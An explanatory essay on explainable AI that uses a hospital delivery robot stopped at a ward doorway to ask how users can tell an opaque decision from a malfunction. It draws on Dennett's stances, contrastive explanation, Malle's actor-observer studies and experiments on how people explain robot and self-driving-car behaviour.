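# Why users ask AI systems for reasons, and how an explanation can tell a decision from a malfunction

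## Why can't a user see whether an AI system decided or failed?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Much of the field deals with single events, such as a refused loan or a robot's odd choice of route. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of more than 250 social science publications, reports that people tend to ask why when an event seems abnormal or unexpected. They want a stable model of what surprised them so they can predict and control it next time.

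When a machine does something unexpected, the user often cannot tell whether the behavior was intended. The system may have followed a rule the user had never heard of, or it may have broken.

### A robot stops at a doorway

Suppose a delivery robot carrying supplies along a hospital corridor stops at the open doorway of a ward and stays there. A nurse inside is waiting for the supplies. She can see the robot but nothing in its way, and there are at least three possible explanations for why it stopped.

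A nurse who sees a hospital robot stopped at the doorway to a ward can't tell why it stopped just by looking at it. The hospital may have a rule that keeps robots out of that ward, and the robot's software is applying it. Or the robot may have learned to avoid doorways in training, for example because collisions lowered its score and tended to happen near doorways. Nobody chose that habit, but it's awkward to call it a malfunction because no part of the robot is broken. A third possibility is that the robot's depth sensor is faulty and registers a wall where the doorway is.

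What the nurse should do depends on why the robot stopped. If a rule stopped it, she should fetch the supplies from the doorway, or complain to whoever wrote the rule if she thinks it is a bad one. Restarting the robot won't help, because the rule will still be there when it comes back on. Restarting won't change a learned habit either, and nobody wrote the habit as a rule, so she should report it to the developer, who can retrain the system. If a sensor has died, the robot needs a reset or a repair, and complaining about hospital policy won't help. A wrong guess can also do damage. If she mistakes the stop for a glitch and pushes the robot over the threshold, she may be overriding a rule meant to keep an infection from spreading.

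People seem to want different things from an explanation in these situations. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), participants compared two styles of machine-written commentary on an agent playing the arcade game *Frogger*, and considered which style they would want if a robot failed, or if it behaved unexpectedly without failing. They mostly wanted detail in both cases. After a failure, they wanted it so they could fix the robot. After unexpected behaviour, they wanted to see the situation from the robot's point of view and find out why it hadn't done what they expected. But the researchers treated failure and unexpected behaviour as separate cases, so participants, unlike the nurse, didn't have to work out which had happened.

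### What the nurse is missing

Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He quotes the philosopher David Lewis, for whom explaining an event means trying to pass on information about its causal history to someone else. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows that a decision was good but need not describe how anyone reached it.

Lewis's picture starts from an inequality, since one side has the information and the other side wants it. Information asymmetry is the name for this: one party to an interaction (the robot, or its maker) has information about why something happened that the other party, the user, lacks. Between people it is an ordinary condition. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, point out that people normally know their own reasons for acting, while observers normally have no access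 to the decision process and must piece it together from imagination, context and general knowledge. (They also hold that people explain deliberate acts mostly by the agent's reasons, and unintended behaviour by mere causes.)

A true statement does not always remove the asymmetry. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a loan applicant who is told only that the algorithm output a "no". They argue that this may be a reason why the bank refused the loan, but it explains the refusal no better than "because I said so" explains to a child why there is no second piece of candy. They require an explanation to be relevant to the purpose of the question and to let the hearer act in a more informed way. At the doorway, "The navigation software issued a stop command" fails this test. It is true whether the stop came from the rule, the learned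 habit or the sensor fault, so the nurse knows no better what to do. Besold and Uckelman add that an explanation need only be approximately true. That seems right for many purposes, but at the doorway even an approximate explanation must distinguish the rule from the fault.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that the person "is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes". Opacity is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the person: the robot may be clear enough to the technician who can read its logs but opaque to the nurse. Grasping a causal explanation means knowing what caused the outcome and how the outcome would change if the cause did. The rule explains the robot's stop if taking the ward off a list of forbidden rooms, and changing nothing else, would get it moving, while the fault explains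 the stop if replacing the sensor would. The nurse needs to know which change would make a difference, but she can know this without understanding the circuitry, just as a person can know what a volume switch does without understanding the amplifier.

An opaque decision is behaviour that follows from the system's rules, goals or policy, where the user cannot see which. A malfunction is behaviour caused by a fault that stops the system from doing what its makers built it to do. Engineers make finer distinctions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists faults, errors and failures as separate threats to a system's dependability. In the lecture slides *Dependability foundations*, which build on that article, "failure" refers only to a system ceasing to deliver the intended service. When a robot doesn't bring supplies to the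 bedside, it looks like a failure to the nurse, but if the hospital intended that no robot should enter the ward, the robot has done its job. The nurse can't tell whether the robot has failed without knowing what the hospital intended, which she can't see either.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Vaassen separates three sources of opacity. First, an institution may not tell people that it relies on an AI system, or how the system works. In the example, the hospital never put up a notice about its no-robots rule. Second, people may lack the expertise to understand an available explanation, as when the robot displays an error code and only a technician knows that it means a lost depth signal. Third, a machine learning system may be so complex that even its engineers do not fully understand it. The robot's tendency to avoid doorways may be encoded in millions of numerical weights, with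 no line of code that mentions doorways.

Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity can each hide more than one kind of cause, whether a rule, a fault or a learned habit. A manufacturer can keep quiet about a bad batch of sensors, and a rule can sit in a configuration file that the hospital would show to anyone but no nurse could read. Disclosure addresses secrecy, while a plain-language translation addresses lack of expertise. Neither helps much when nobody has the information. The maker of a robot with a strange learned habit may know little more about the habit than the nurse does, except how to investigate it.

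Some critics think that demanding transparency holds machines to an unfair standard. Vaassen cites Zerilli and colleagues, who object that human decision-makers can be just as mysterious, since people rely on judges without deeply understanding how their brains work. He answers in part that a human committee usually explains its decision in coarse terms, by what its members believed and wanted ("the references were unconvincing"), and nobody asks about their neurons. An AI system may not be able to give this kind of explanation, because many philosophers deny that current algorithms have beliefs and goals to report. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had offered a way around this dispute half a century earlier.

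### Physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies, which he called stances, that a person might use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. Someone taking the physical stance uses an object's actual state and the laws of nature to predict, for example, that a branch will break when the snow comes. Someone taking the design stance ignores what the object is made of and relies on what its parts are for, as when predicting that a match will light when struck. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as having certain information and goals, and predicts that it will do the most rational thing given both.

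Dennett thought that a player's best hope against a good chess computer was the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as if it had beliefs. He thought so because the chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design. He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. He thought the stance was justified because it gave usable predictions when nothing else did.

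The design and intentional stances are convenient, but they rely on assumptions. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that every part works. Someone who takes the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so that the machine will do what is rational. A breakdown therefore undermines both stances. If a delivery robot has a dead sensor, nobody can predict what it will do from its goals, or from the blueprint, which describes a robot with a working sensor. Dennett therefore claims that a malfunction can be predicted only from the physical stance, except in machines designed to fail after a certain time. He also notes that people generally keep the physical stance for breakdowns, but the faults in his examples are easy to find, such as a computer that isn't plugged in or is full of flood water. A sensor that returns a plausible but wrong distance is harder to identify, because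 the nurse would have to examine the hardware and has no way to do it.

In Dennett's account, a person takes the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner, and the physical stance as its repairman. The nurse's options match these roles fairly well. Contesting a rule means treating the robot, or the people behind it, as having aims. Changing a learned habit requires a redesigner, and fixing a dead sensor requires a repairman. The learned habit fits least well because nobody designed it.

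A person can also keep the wrong stance for a long time without noticing. Dennett observes that when a prediction about someone fails, people first revise what they think he knows or wants (he must not have heard, he must not know English) and only later question his rationality. The nurse is likely to do the same, supposing that the robot may have detected something on the floor or may have a more urgent delivery. Such an explanation is nearly always available, because behaviour is evidence of a belief only if one assumes a desire. In Dennett's example, a man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if one assumes he wants to stay dry. Likewise, the robot's stopping is evidence that the ward is off limits only if one assumes that the robot is working and follows rules, and whether it is working is what the nurse wanted to know.

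### Stopped rather than what?

The nurse can learn more from a comparison than from a single stop, and most why-questions already contain a comparison. Such questions, which philosophers call contrastive, have the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the asker expected. When the robot stops at the doorway, the obvious foil is that it goes in. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) proposes a way for robots to identify which of their own actions need explaining. The method relies on a similar expectation. Opening a door and moving through it usually occur together, so a person who sees a robot open a door expects it to go through.

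The right explanation depends on the foil, the alternative that the user has in mind. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that to explain a contrast, one must cite a cause that made the difference between the event and the foil. In many cases, this is a cause that was present where the event happened and has no counterpart where it did not. If a user asks why the robot stopped rather than going in, the rule, the habit and the fault could each be the answer. If the user asks why it stopped today rather than yesterday, a rule that has been in force for a year can't explain the difference, but a sensor that died overnight can. If the user asks why it stopped here rather than at the identical doorway across the corridor a minute earlier, the sensor can't explain the difference because it was already dead then, but a rule about this one ward can. Lipton concedes that real cases seldom offer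 only one difference. Here, the sensor may have died on the same night that the hospital changed its rules.

Most people just ask "Why did it stop?" and leave the listener to guess the foil, the alternative they have in mind. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg studied how listeners make that guess by giving 200 people 15 short scenes, five situations in three versions each. In one situation, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. One group chose what the questioner had meant: why Sally and not Frank, why open the window and not leave it shut, or why the window and not the air conditioning. Three other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the chosen foils, at .82, compared with .62 for closeness and .58 for what could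 happen next. The three sets of judgements also correlated strongly with one another, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the task to four language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models' choices of foil were much less closely related to their own judgements of what could have happened instead than people's were. Those judgements accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in people's choices, 37 per cent in GPT-5.2's, and 3 per cent in those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

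The human participants were told to assume that the questioner knew the same facts about the scene as they did, an advantage that nobody has at the doorway. A hospital manager who has known about the no-robots rule for years may well think the nurse is asking why this ward has the rule and the next one doesn't, when the nurse has never heard of it and wants to know whether to call a technician.

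## What does a person who acts know that an observer does not?

Suppose a porter, rather than a robot, stops at the ward doorway with the supplies. The nurse still can't see why, but she can ask him, and he can probably tell her. Psychologists call the person who performs a behaviour the actor, and the person who sees or hears of it and tries to explain it the observer. Since the early 1970s, they have been comparing how actors and observers explain behaviour.

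Bertram Malle, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, worked out a detailed account of the difference with Joshua Knobe, Sarah Nelson and others. They call it the folk-conceptual theory because it describes the concepts ordinary people use to make sense of one another. The theory could be right about those concepts even if the concepts are wrong about how minds work.

### Reasons, causes and what lies behind reasons

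People distinguish things done on purpose from things that just happen. In *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, Malle (1997) reports that students who judged 20 described behaviours agreed almost perfectly on which were intentional, whether or not they were given a definition of the word. Five conditions mattered. The actor must want an outcome, believe that the behaviour will lead to it, form an intention, have the skill to carry it out and be aware of doing so. For example, if a man means to flip a penny onto heads and succeeds, most people won't say he did it intentionally unless they have evidence that he has learned the skill.

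How people explain a behaviour depends on whether they see it as intentional. Malle and colleagues give the example of a student called Anne, who studied all night because she wanted to do well, and who was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. Anne chose to study in order to do well, so the first is a reason explanation, which cites the beliefs or desires in light of which the agent chose to act. Nobody supposes that she chose to be nervous, so the second is a cause explanation, which cites what brought about an unintentional behaviour.

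Someone who gives a reason explanation assumes that the agent was aware of the reason. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room" doesn't make sense if Anne didn't know that he had helped. The speaker also assumes that the act was sensible given what the agent wanted and believed. Someone who gives a cause explanation doesn't have to assume either of these things.

Some explanations of deliberate acts don't mention the agent's reasons. Knobe and Malle (2002), in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, consider why Jessie punished her son. "Because she thought he broke the window" gives her reason, but "Because she is a tyrant" doesn't, since Jessie never thought "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son". The second is a causal history explanation, which explains an intentional act by what led to the agent's reasons, such as character, upbringing or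 culture. Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, adds explanations by enabling factors, as when a basketball player makes her free throws because she practised all week. Explanations of this kind cover how she succeeded, on the assumption that she was trying.

To check that people switch between causes and reasons in this way, Malle had one group of students rate how intentional 20 behaviours were and another group explain them. The ratings predicted whether the second group would give causes or reasons, with a correlation of .93. He then tested the reverse by attaching either a reason or a cause to each of two ambiguous behaviours (Anne drove above the speed limit, Vince interrupted his mother). Participants judged the behaviour intentional when they read a reason and unintentional when they read a cause.

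A listener can tell from the form of an explanation whether the speaker is describing a decision or an accident. She may also accept that classification without noticing, and the speaker may have chosen it for convenience. In an example from Malle, a racquetball player who hits his opponent will tend to say "I didn't see you", which presents the blow as unintentional and limits the blame.

The theory makes two further distinctions among reasons, the first between beliefs and desires. If Ian has been working late, an observer can cite a desire (he wants a promotion) or a belief (he realises the project is due in a week). Often it hardly matters which, because one implies the other. But beliefs tend to include the details of a decision, such as the options the person rejected and the consequences he foresaw, while a desire mostly shows what he wanted.

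The other distinction is in the wording. "She turned on the sprinkler because the plants were dry" and "She turned on the sprinkler because she thought the plants were dry" attribute the same belief to her. The words "she thought" are a mental state marker, and a speaker who includes them hints that the plants may not have been dry.

### Person or situation?

For decades, textbooks described the difference between actors and observers using Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett's 1972 proposal that actors attribute their actions to the situation, while observers attribute the same actions to the actor's stable dispositions. One of their examples, which Knobe and Malle retell, is a person who reacts to an insult with a burst of rage. An observer concludes that she is irritable, but only she knows that the insult was the latest in a long series.

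Reviewers came to call this pattern pervasive and firmly established. In 2006 Malle published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 173 studies from 113 articles. According to a summary by Malle and colleagues, the average effect was between −0.015 and 0.095, depending on the statistical model and the scores used. These figures are values of *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Correcting for possible publication bias brought the average to zero.

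The average hides some differences. The predicted effect held for negative events but reversed for positive ones, so the two cancelled out. It also held when the event was hypothetical or when researchers portrayed the actor as very unusual. In the 20 studies that let people explain in their own words instead of filling in rating scales, the effect came to 0.32, which is not negligible. Malle and his co-workers therefore collected free explanations in their own studies, to give the older hypothesis its best chance.

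They also object to the categories themselves. Suppose a woman yelled at a man "because he broke the window", or "because it was so hot outside". Both explanations cite the situation, so Jones and Nisbett must group them together and predict that actors will favour both. But the woman was thinking about the broken window when she yelled, and she need not have been thinking about the heat. The folk-conceptual theory therefore classes the window as a belief reason without a marker, which actors should favour, and the heat as causal history, which observers should favour.

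A later experiment did find something like the classic pattern. In *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, Böhm and Pfister (2015) asked 50 psychology students to imagine 20 short events and give one explanation for each. Half read the events in the first person, as actors, and half in the third person, as observers. Observers cited a lasting disposition more often than actors did (99 times to 47), while actors more often cited a feature of whatever they were reacting to (164 times to 87).

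This result calls for caution, partly because the events were imaginary, which is one of the conditions under which Malle's meta-analysis had found the effect. Only four of the 20 events were classed as actions, and the others included winning a lottery and being afraid of a dog. Also, one team of raters coded all the actors' explanations and a different team coded all the observers', so differences between the teams may explain some of the gap.

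At least one textbook includes part of the correction. Macmillan's *The Fundamental Attribution Error* keeps the older account but makes an exception for intentional and admirable actions, which people more often attribute to their own good reasons. This exception is narrower than the finding behind it, since in one of the 2007 studies actors gave relatively more reasons than observers for behaviours that included insults, teasing and lies.

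### Six studies of actors and observers

The folk-conceptual theory predicts three differences between how actors and observers explain an action. Actors should give relatively more reasons and fewer causal histories. Their reasons should include relatively more beliefs and fewer desires, and they should more often state a belief without a marker such as "I thought".

Malle and colleagues tested these predictions in six studies. They first asked students to recall the last time they had tried to explain their own behaviour and somebody else's. Since people might choose different sorts of behaviour in the two roles, the researchers next supplied the behaviours, such as telling a lie or going out of one's way to help a friend, and asked for a specific occasion. In the third study, they recorded pairs of students talking about an upsetting or confusing event and picked out the explanations that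 came up unprompted, mostly by looking for words like "because". The last three studies varied what observers knew and were trying to achieve.

| Study | Participants and task | Reasons (*d*) | Beliefs (*d*) | Markers (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 students recalled explanations they had given | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 221 students explained behaviours from a set list | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
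| 3 | 76 students talked in pairs | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 398 students explained surprising or puzzling acts | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 50 students explained events in a personal conflict, and 50 strangers explained the same events | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.41 (not significant) |
| 6 | 29 pairs, an actor and a stranger, explained events in the actor's story | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.42 (not significant) |
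| Pooled | These six studies and three more | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

*The rows for Studies 4 to 6 compare actors with strangers. The figures for Study 6 come from the 15 pairs who had no instructions about making a good impression.*

The pooled effects have 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.57 to 0.81 for reasons, 0.27 to 0.54 for beliefs and 0.28 to 0.62 for markers. The results of the nine studies varied no more than expected by chance. In the same data, the person-situation difference averaged 0.03 and was significant only in the study with the set list. Observers did not reliably cite more personality traits than actors either. Traits appeared in only 5 per cent of all explanations, while about two thirds referred to somebody's mental states.

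Despite the 0.69, observers in the study with the set list still explained intentional behaviours mostly by reasons, though less so than actors did. Observers gave on average 0.99 reasons and 0.42 causal histories for each behaviour, while actors gave 1.27 reasons and 0.23 causal histories. Observers clearly gave more causal histories than reasons only in the first study, where both groups gave unusually many causal histories.

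The participants were undergraduates, mostly from introductory psychology courses, and all from North America. Malle and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist cultures may explain their own group's behaviour the way people elsewhere explain their own individual behaviour, which would remove some of the differences. All nine studies came from the same research group, which used a coding scheme built around its own theory. The marker results are based on little data because only belief reasons count towards them, and the 1.20 figure comes from about 34 behaviours. Still, the difference in reasons appeared in recall, in ordinary conversation and in matched pairs explaining identical events, so people's choice of which behaviours to explain can't account for all of it.

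### Do actors know more, or do they want to look good?

Malle and his co-workers propose two processes behind these differences, information access and motivation. Information access means that actors can recall their reasons, while observers have to infer them. Knobe and Malle point out that the actor's advantage varies with the type of information and is greatest for her reasons. She may know only a little more about the situation than an observer who is there with her, and a close friend may judge her personality better than she does.

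Access should affect beliefs more than desires. An observer can often guess what somebody wants from how he moves or what people generally want in that setting, but his beliefs about his options are particular to him. The mechanism is different for markers. When the actor turns on the sprinkler, she is thinking about dry plants, not about her belief that they are dry, so she has little reason to mention that belief.

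Actors usually care more than observers do about how they come across, which gives them a stronger motive to explain their actions with reasons. Reasons make a person look like a rational agent in control of what she does, while causal histories make her look driven by her upbringing or temperament.

If actors give more reasons because they have more information, observers who knew the actor well or were there at the time should explain the act more as actors do. In Study 4 the researchers compared people explaining the behaviour of someone they knew well with people explaining a stranger's behaviour, and observers who had seen a stranger's puzzling act with observers who had only heard about one. Neither comparison showed a difference in the balance of reasons and causal histories (*d* = 0.08 in both). Being present did seem to affect the use of markers, since observers who had been there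 left them off as often as actors did, but that comparison included only 14 strangers.

Malle and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in Study 4. The observers chose which behaviours to explain, and someone explaining a stranger's behaviour will probably pick something easy. Study 5 removed that choice by having an experimenter select the events. Students described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent. The experimenter picked eight to ten events from the recording, including things the other person had done, and asked the student to explain them. Then a stranger listened to the recording and explained the same events.

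This time, knowing the person did help people give belief reasons. People close to the other party in the conflict gave 0.98 belief reasons per behaviour, while the matched strangers gave 0.60. For example, one woman had announced that she would be staying two nights. The person who knew her explained that she thought it would be more convenient, since she had plans with a friend on Saturday morning. The stranger could only say that she was letting him know it would be two nights.

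But closeness again made no difference to the balance between reasons and causal histories (*d* = −0.04). The researchers suggest that somebody who knows a person well learns more about both her background and her reasons, so the balance stays the same. This seems plausible, but it also means that their measure is a poor guide to how much an observer knows, because it reflects only the proportions.

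In Study 6 the researchers changed the observers' motives but not their knowledge. Strangers listened to a recording of an actor telling a story from their life, then answered questions about why the actor had done various things. The researchers told some of the strangers to make the actor look as good as possible. They gave 1.81 reasons per behaviour, compared with 1.04 from the other strangers and 1.79 from ordinary actors. The difference between actors and observers fell from *d* = 1.03 to an estimated 0.20.

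Malle and colleagues conclude from this that motivation is enough to overcome the difference in reasons and is its main source. The experiment was small, with 14 pairs in the impression condition and 15 in the control condition, and the increase in observers' reasons fell just short of significance. The researchers also had to estimate the 0.20, because the strangers who were trying to impress and the ordinary actors were explaining different events.

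A larger problem with using Study 6 to play down the role of information is that nobody checked whether the strangers' reasons were true. The strangers who were trying to impress hedged more, with phrases like "I guess" and "maybe", and most of the explanations they hedged were reasons. A stranger who says "I guess she wanted to help" has supplied a reason without learning anything about the actor. So the result suggests that observers can come up with reasons when they make the effort, but the gap between what they know and what the actor knows may be as wide as before.

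It isn't certain that actors know their own reasons either. If they give more reasons only because they want to look good, there is no need to suppose that they have any special access to them. If they are recalling what they actually considered when they decided, then they do have access that observers lack. Malle and colleagues leave this open. One result from Study 6 counts against the view that it is all about looking good: actors told to make a good impression gave no larger a share of reasons than actors with no such instruction. (Whether an AI system has this kind of access to its own workings is a separate question, and evidence about people can't settle it.)

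### Which behaviours make people wonder why

In 1997, Malle and Knobe asked which behaviours people want explained. Malle reports that they assumed a person wonders why something happened only if she is aware of it, cannot already explain it, and finds this relevant enough to want an explanation.

They predicted that actors would seldom wonder about their own deliberate acts, since actors think they know the reasons, and would wonder instead about things that just happen to them, such as a sudden mood. They expected observers to wonder about other people's deliberate acts, because these reveal something about the person and have social consequences. They also expected each side to wonder most about what it could observe best, which is thoughts and feelings for actors and outward behaviour for observers.

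To test this, they coded three twentieth-century novels and college students' records of their daily thoughts. They took explanations that people gave themselves from students' memories and seven personal diaries, and explanations given to others from memories and conversation transcripts.

| | Share about intentional behaviour | Share about observable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Actors wondering why | 27% | 33% |
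| Observers wondering why | 67% | 74% |
| Actors explaining to themselves | 26% | 30% |
| Observers explaining to themselves | 65% | 74% |
| Actors and observers explaining to somebody else | 62% | 70% |

Actors privately puzzle over their moods and lapses, but the last row shows that they mostly talk about their deliberate acts when they explain themselves to others. Malle and Knobe had predicted this too. They reasoned that when actors explain themselves to someone else, they are answering an observer's question.

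The difference seems to begin with what people notice. Malle describes three later studies in which pairs of strangers talked and then wrote down everything that was going on with themselves and their partner. On average, they listed 2.3 more observable events and 1.1 more intentional events for their partner than for themselves.

These figures come closer to the nurse's situation than anything in the 2007 paper, and she meets all three conditions for wondering why. But the figures don't measure how often people wonder about a machine's decisions compared with its faults. Coders had to classify every behaviour as intentional or unintentional, and the nurse is asking because she can't do that. Observers also wondered less about unintentional behaviour because, according to Malle, it seldom matters to them, whereas a dead sensor matters a good deal to someone waiting for supplies.

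### From giving reasons to asking for them

In their 2007 paper, Malle and colleagues measured how people give explanations, not when they request them. In most of the studies the researchers themselves asked for the explanation, and in the conversation study they counted explanations rather than questions. An observer who doesn't know an actor's reasons might ask for them, but she might also guess, or not care. Concluding from these results that people ask for reasons because they lack them therefore takes a further inference, which writers on AI can easily overlook.

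Malle had reached much the same conclusion by argument ten years earlier. He wrote that people presume actors know their own reasons, so the default way to understand a deliberate act is to ask the person who did it. He thought people may still question the answer. If Anne says she went to the kitchen to get water for Ben's plants, Ben may ask since when she has cared about his plants, or point out that they aren't dry, or that it is four in the morning.

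The argument depends on the assumption that the person who acts knows why they did it. The nurse can assume this about a porter without much thought. With a robot, she may not know whether there are any reasons to ask for, or whether to ask the robot or its maker.

Malle and his co-workers write about "information access" in describing their findings, not "information asymmetry". Knobe and Malle come closest with "asymmetries in information access", but they use these to explain why actors and observers judge a behaviour differently, and don't discuss requests there. It is unclear who first applied the term "information asymmetry" to the 2007 results and used them to explain why people question machines.

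Researchers on explainable AI knew the work. Miller cites the 2007 paper, and *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) relates the explanations people expect from robots to beliefs, desires and causal histories. The field also invites the comparison because its usual setup puts the machine in the actor's place and the user in the observer's. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on machines that explain themselves and found that in almost all of it the machine was explaining its behaviour to a human user.

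In the 2007 paper, the difference in beliefs is probably the best support for the information-asymmetry reading. It shrank in Study 5, where people who knew the person could say what she had planned for Saturday and strangers could not. Even there, Malle and colleagues suspect that knowledge was not enough, and that people also had to want to show the person in a good light. The difference in reasons is larger, but they attribute it mainly to motivation, and it didn't shrink when observers knew the actor well.

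## Do people explain machines the way they explain each other?

Malle and his colleagues compared people only with other people, so applying their results to a hospital robot means assuming that people explain machines in a similar way. Maartje de Graaf, who studies how people interact with robots, argued for this assumption with Malle in *How People Explain Action* (2017). In Miller's summary, they reasoned that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations that use the same concepts as explanations of human behaviour.

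The argument combines a claim about how people explain machines with a claim about what explanations they want from machines. Someone could explain a machine the way he explains a person, for example by saying his car "doesn't want to start", without wanting the machine to give its reasons.

In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf later wrote that to meet such an expectation, a robot must distinguish its own intentional actions from accidental events, then explain the actions by reasons and the accidents by mere causes. This would solve the nurse's problem, but it is hard for a robot to do. If a faulty depth sensor registers a wall in the doorway, the robot's software has what looks like a good reason to stop, even though a malfunction caused the stop.

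### Ellis in the kitchen

De Graaf and Malle tested the first claim in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) by having people explain matched behaviours of humans and robots. The researchers could then analyse these explanations instead of asking participants outright whether robots have minds. Thellman and de Graaf cite the study as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for humans and robots. People may still use some of those tools more often for one than for the other, just as they give reasons and causal histories in different proportions when explaining their own behaviour and other people's.

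In an earlier experiment, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017, *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*) showed 90 university students pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated eight behaviours on seven-point scales for how intentional, controllable and desirable each was. They also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including a conscious goal, a disposition and an uncontrollable event.

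On average, the students rated the robot's behaviour as about as intentional as the person's (4.16 against 4.14) and slightly less under its control (4.08 against 4.61). In 46 of 58 comparisons, the plausibility of a cause did not differ significantly between person and robot. (Eight behaviours and seven causes should give 56 comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain the other two.) With groups this small, a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations would not have reached significance, so there may be real differences in some of the 46.

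The average intentionality ratings also combine two opposite tendencies. Students rated good behaviours as more intentional when the person did them, but they rated three of the four bad ones (burning the cake, breaking a glass and being frustrated over cooking) as more intentional when the robot did them. One sentence in the results reverses this, but the discussion and the averages both support the direction given here. Students also rated a conscious goal as a more plausible cause when the robot burned the cake (2.3, against 1.4 for the person) or broke the glass (2.5 against 1.6).

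These ratings are low, so few students can have thought the robot smashed the glass on purpose, but they were less ready to rule it out. This is possibly because everybody knows what it is like to drop a glass, whereas people expect a robot to do what its makers programmed it to do.

The list of causes did not include a software bug or a broken part. The closest entry was a temporary state, "psychological or physical", which the students rated 3.9 for the robot's burnt cake and 2.9 for the person's. Some students may have used this entry to mean a fault.

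### A slider between mind and mechanism

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) included malfunction as a possible explanation. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Under each story were two sentences, one explaining the robot's behaviour by a mental state such as curiosity or desire, and the other by a mechanical cause such as calibration or a malfunction. Participants moved a slider towards the sentence they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

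The average was 40.73, a mild preference for the mechanical sentences. Averages for single stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 participants who had no familiarity with robots, 62 averaged below the midpoint and 27 above it. Their individual answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so the overall average came mostly from people who had firmly picked one side or the other.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a robot. They cite an average score significantly above zero, but that test is very easy to pass, because the average would be zero only if every participant pushed every slider all the way to the mechanical end. The scores for individual stories are better evidence, with nine of the 34 averaging above 50.

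Eight of those nine show the robot with exactly one person. The 11 stories with one person averaged about 54, the 21 that the researchers list as having no person averaged about 35, and the two with two people averaged about 29. The researchers report no difference between social and solitary stories, but they looked for one with a principal-components analysis. That method shows whether the same participants tend to score high on the same stories, not whether one group of stories gets higher scores than another. The stories also differed in what the robot did and how the sentences described it, so the presence of a person may not have raised the scores.

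A larger problem for the nurse is that this scale counts an explanation as mechanical whether the robot is working or malfunctioning. A robot that pauses to calibrate its motors is doing what it was built to do, but "it's calibrating" and "it's broken" both count as mechanical. The scale also separates explanations of the same opaque decision. If the robot is following the hospital's rule, "It knows it isn't allowed in" and "It's programmed to stay out" are both correct, but they would fall at opposite ends of the slider. So a person's score doesn't show whether she thinks the robot is working.

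### Household chores and driving

More recent studies examined what people expect a machine to tell them, which is the second half of de Graaf and Malle's hypothesis. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, 180 people in Britain each saw a picture of one of three domestic robots. The three were a Toyota robot with a gripper arm (about 10 out of 100 on a standard scale of human likeness), Nao (about 46) and the very lifelike Nadine (about 97). Each participant read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each one.

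Most explanations attributed some mental capacity to the robot, even to the Toyota machine, and such explanations were more common for more human-like robots. Participants mainly referred to perception, desire and thinking, and rarely mentioned feelings or a choice between alternatives.

The coding scheme defined mental explanations broadly, though. "The fridge was empty" counted as attributing a mental capacity because the robot must have perceived the fridge, but a thermostat's behaviour can also be explained by what it detects. "To keep the plant healthy" counted as a desire, while "it's been programmed to separate lights and darks" counted as non-mental, although the programme presumably has a purpose. The high share of mental explanations is therefore better evidence that people expect to hear about the situation and the purpose than that they think robots have minds. The actions were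 also all ordinary chores that went well, so nobody had to explain a breakdown.

Purpose also dominated explanations of driving. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), which covers 14 driving scenarios and more than 1,300 explanations, found that people judge self-driving cars partly by what the cars seem to be trying to do. Participants thought explanations by purpose ("to let the other car merge" would be one) were better than counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have happened under different conditions. The more an explanation seemed to be about purpose, the better and more trustworthy they found it. It made no difference whether they believed a person or a computer was driving.

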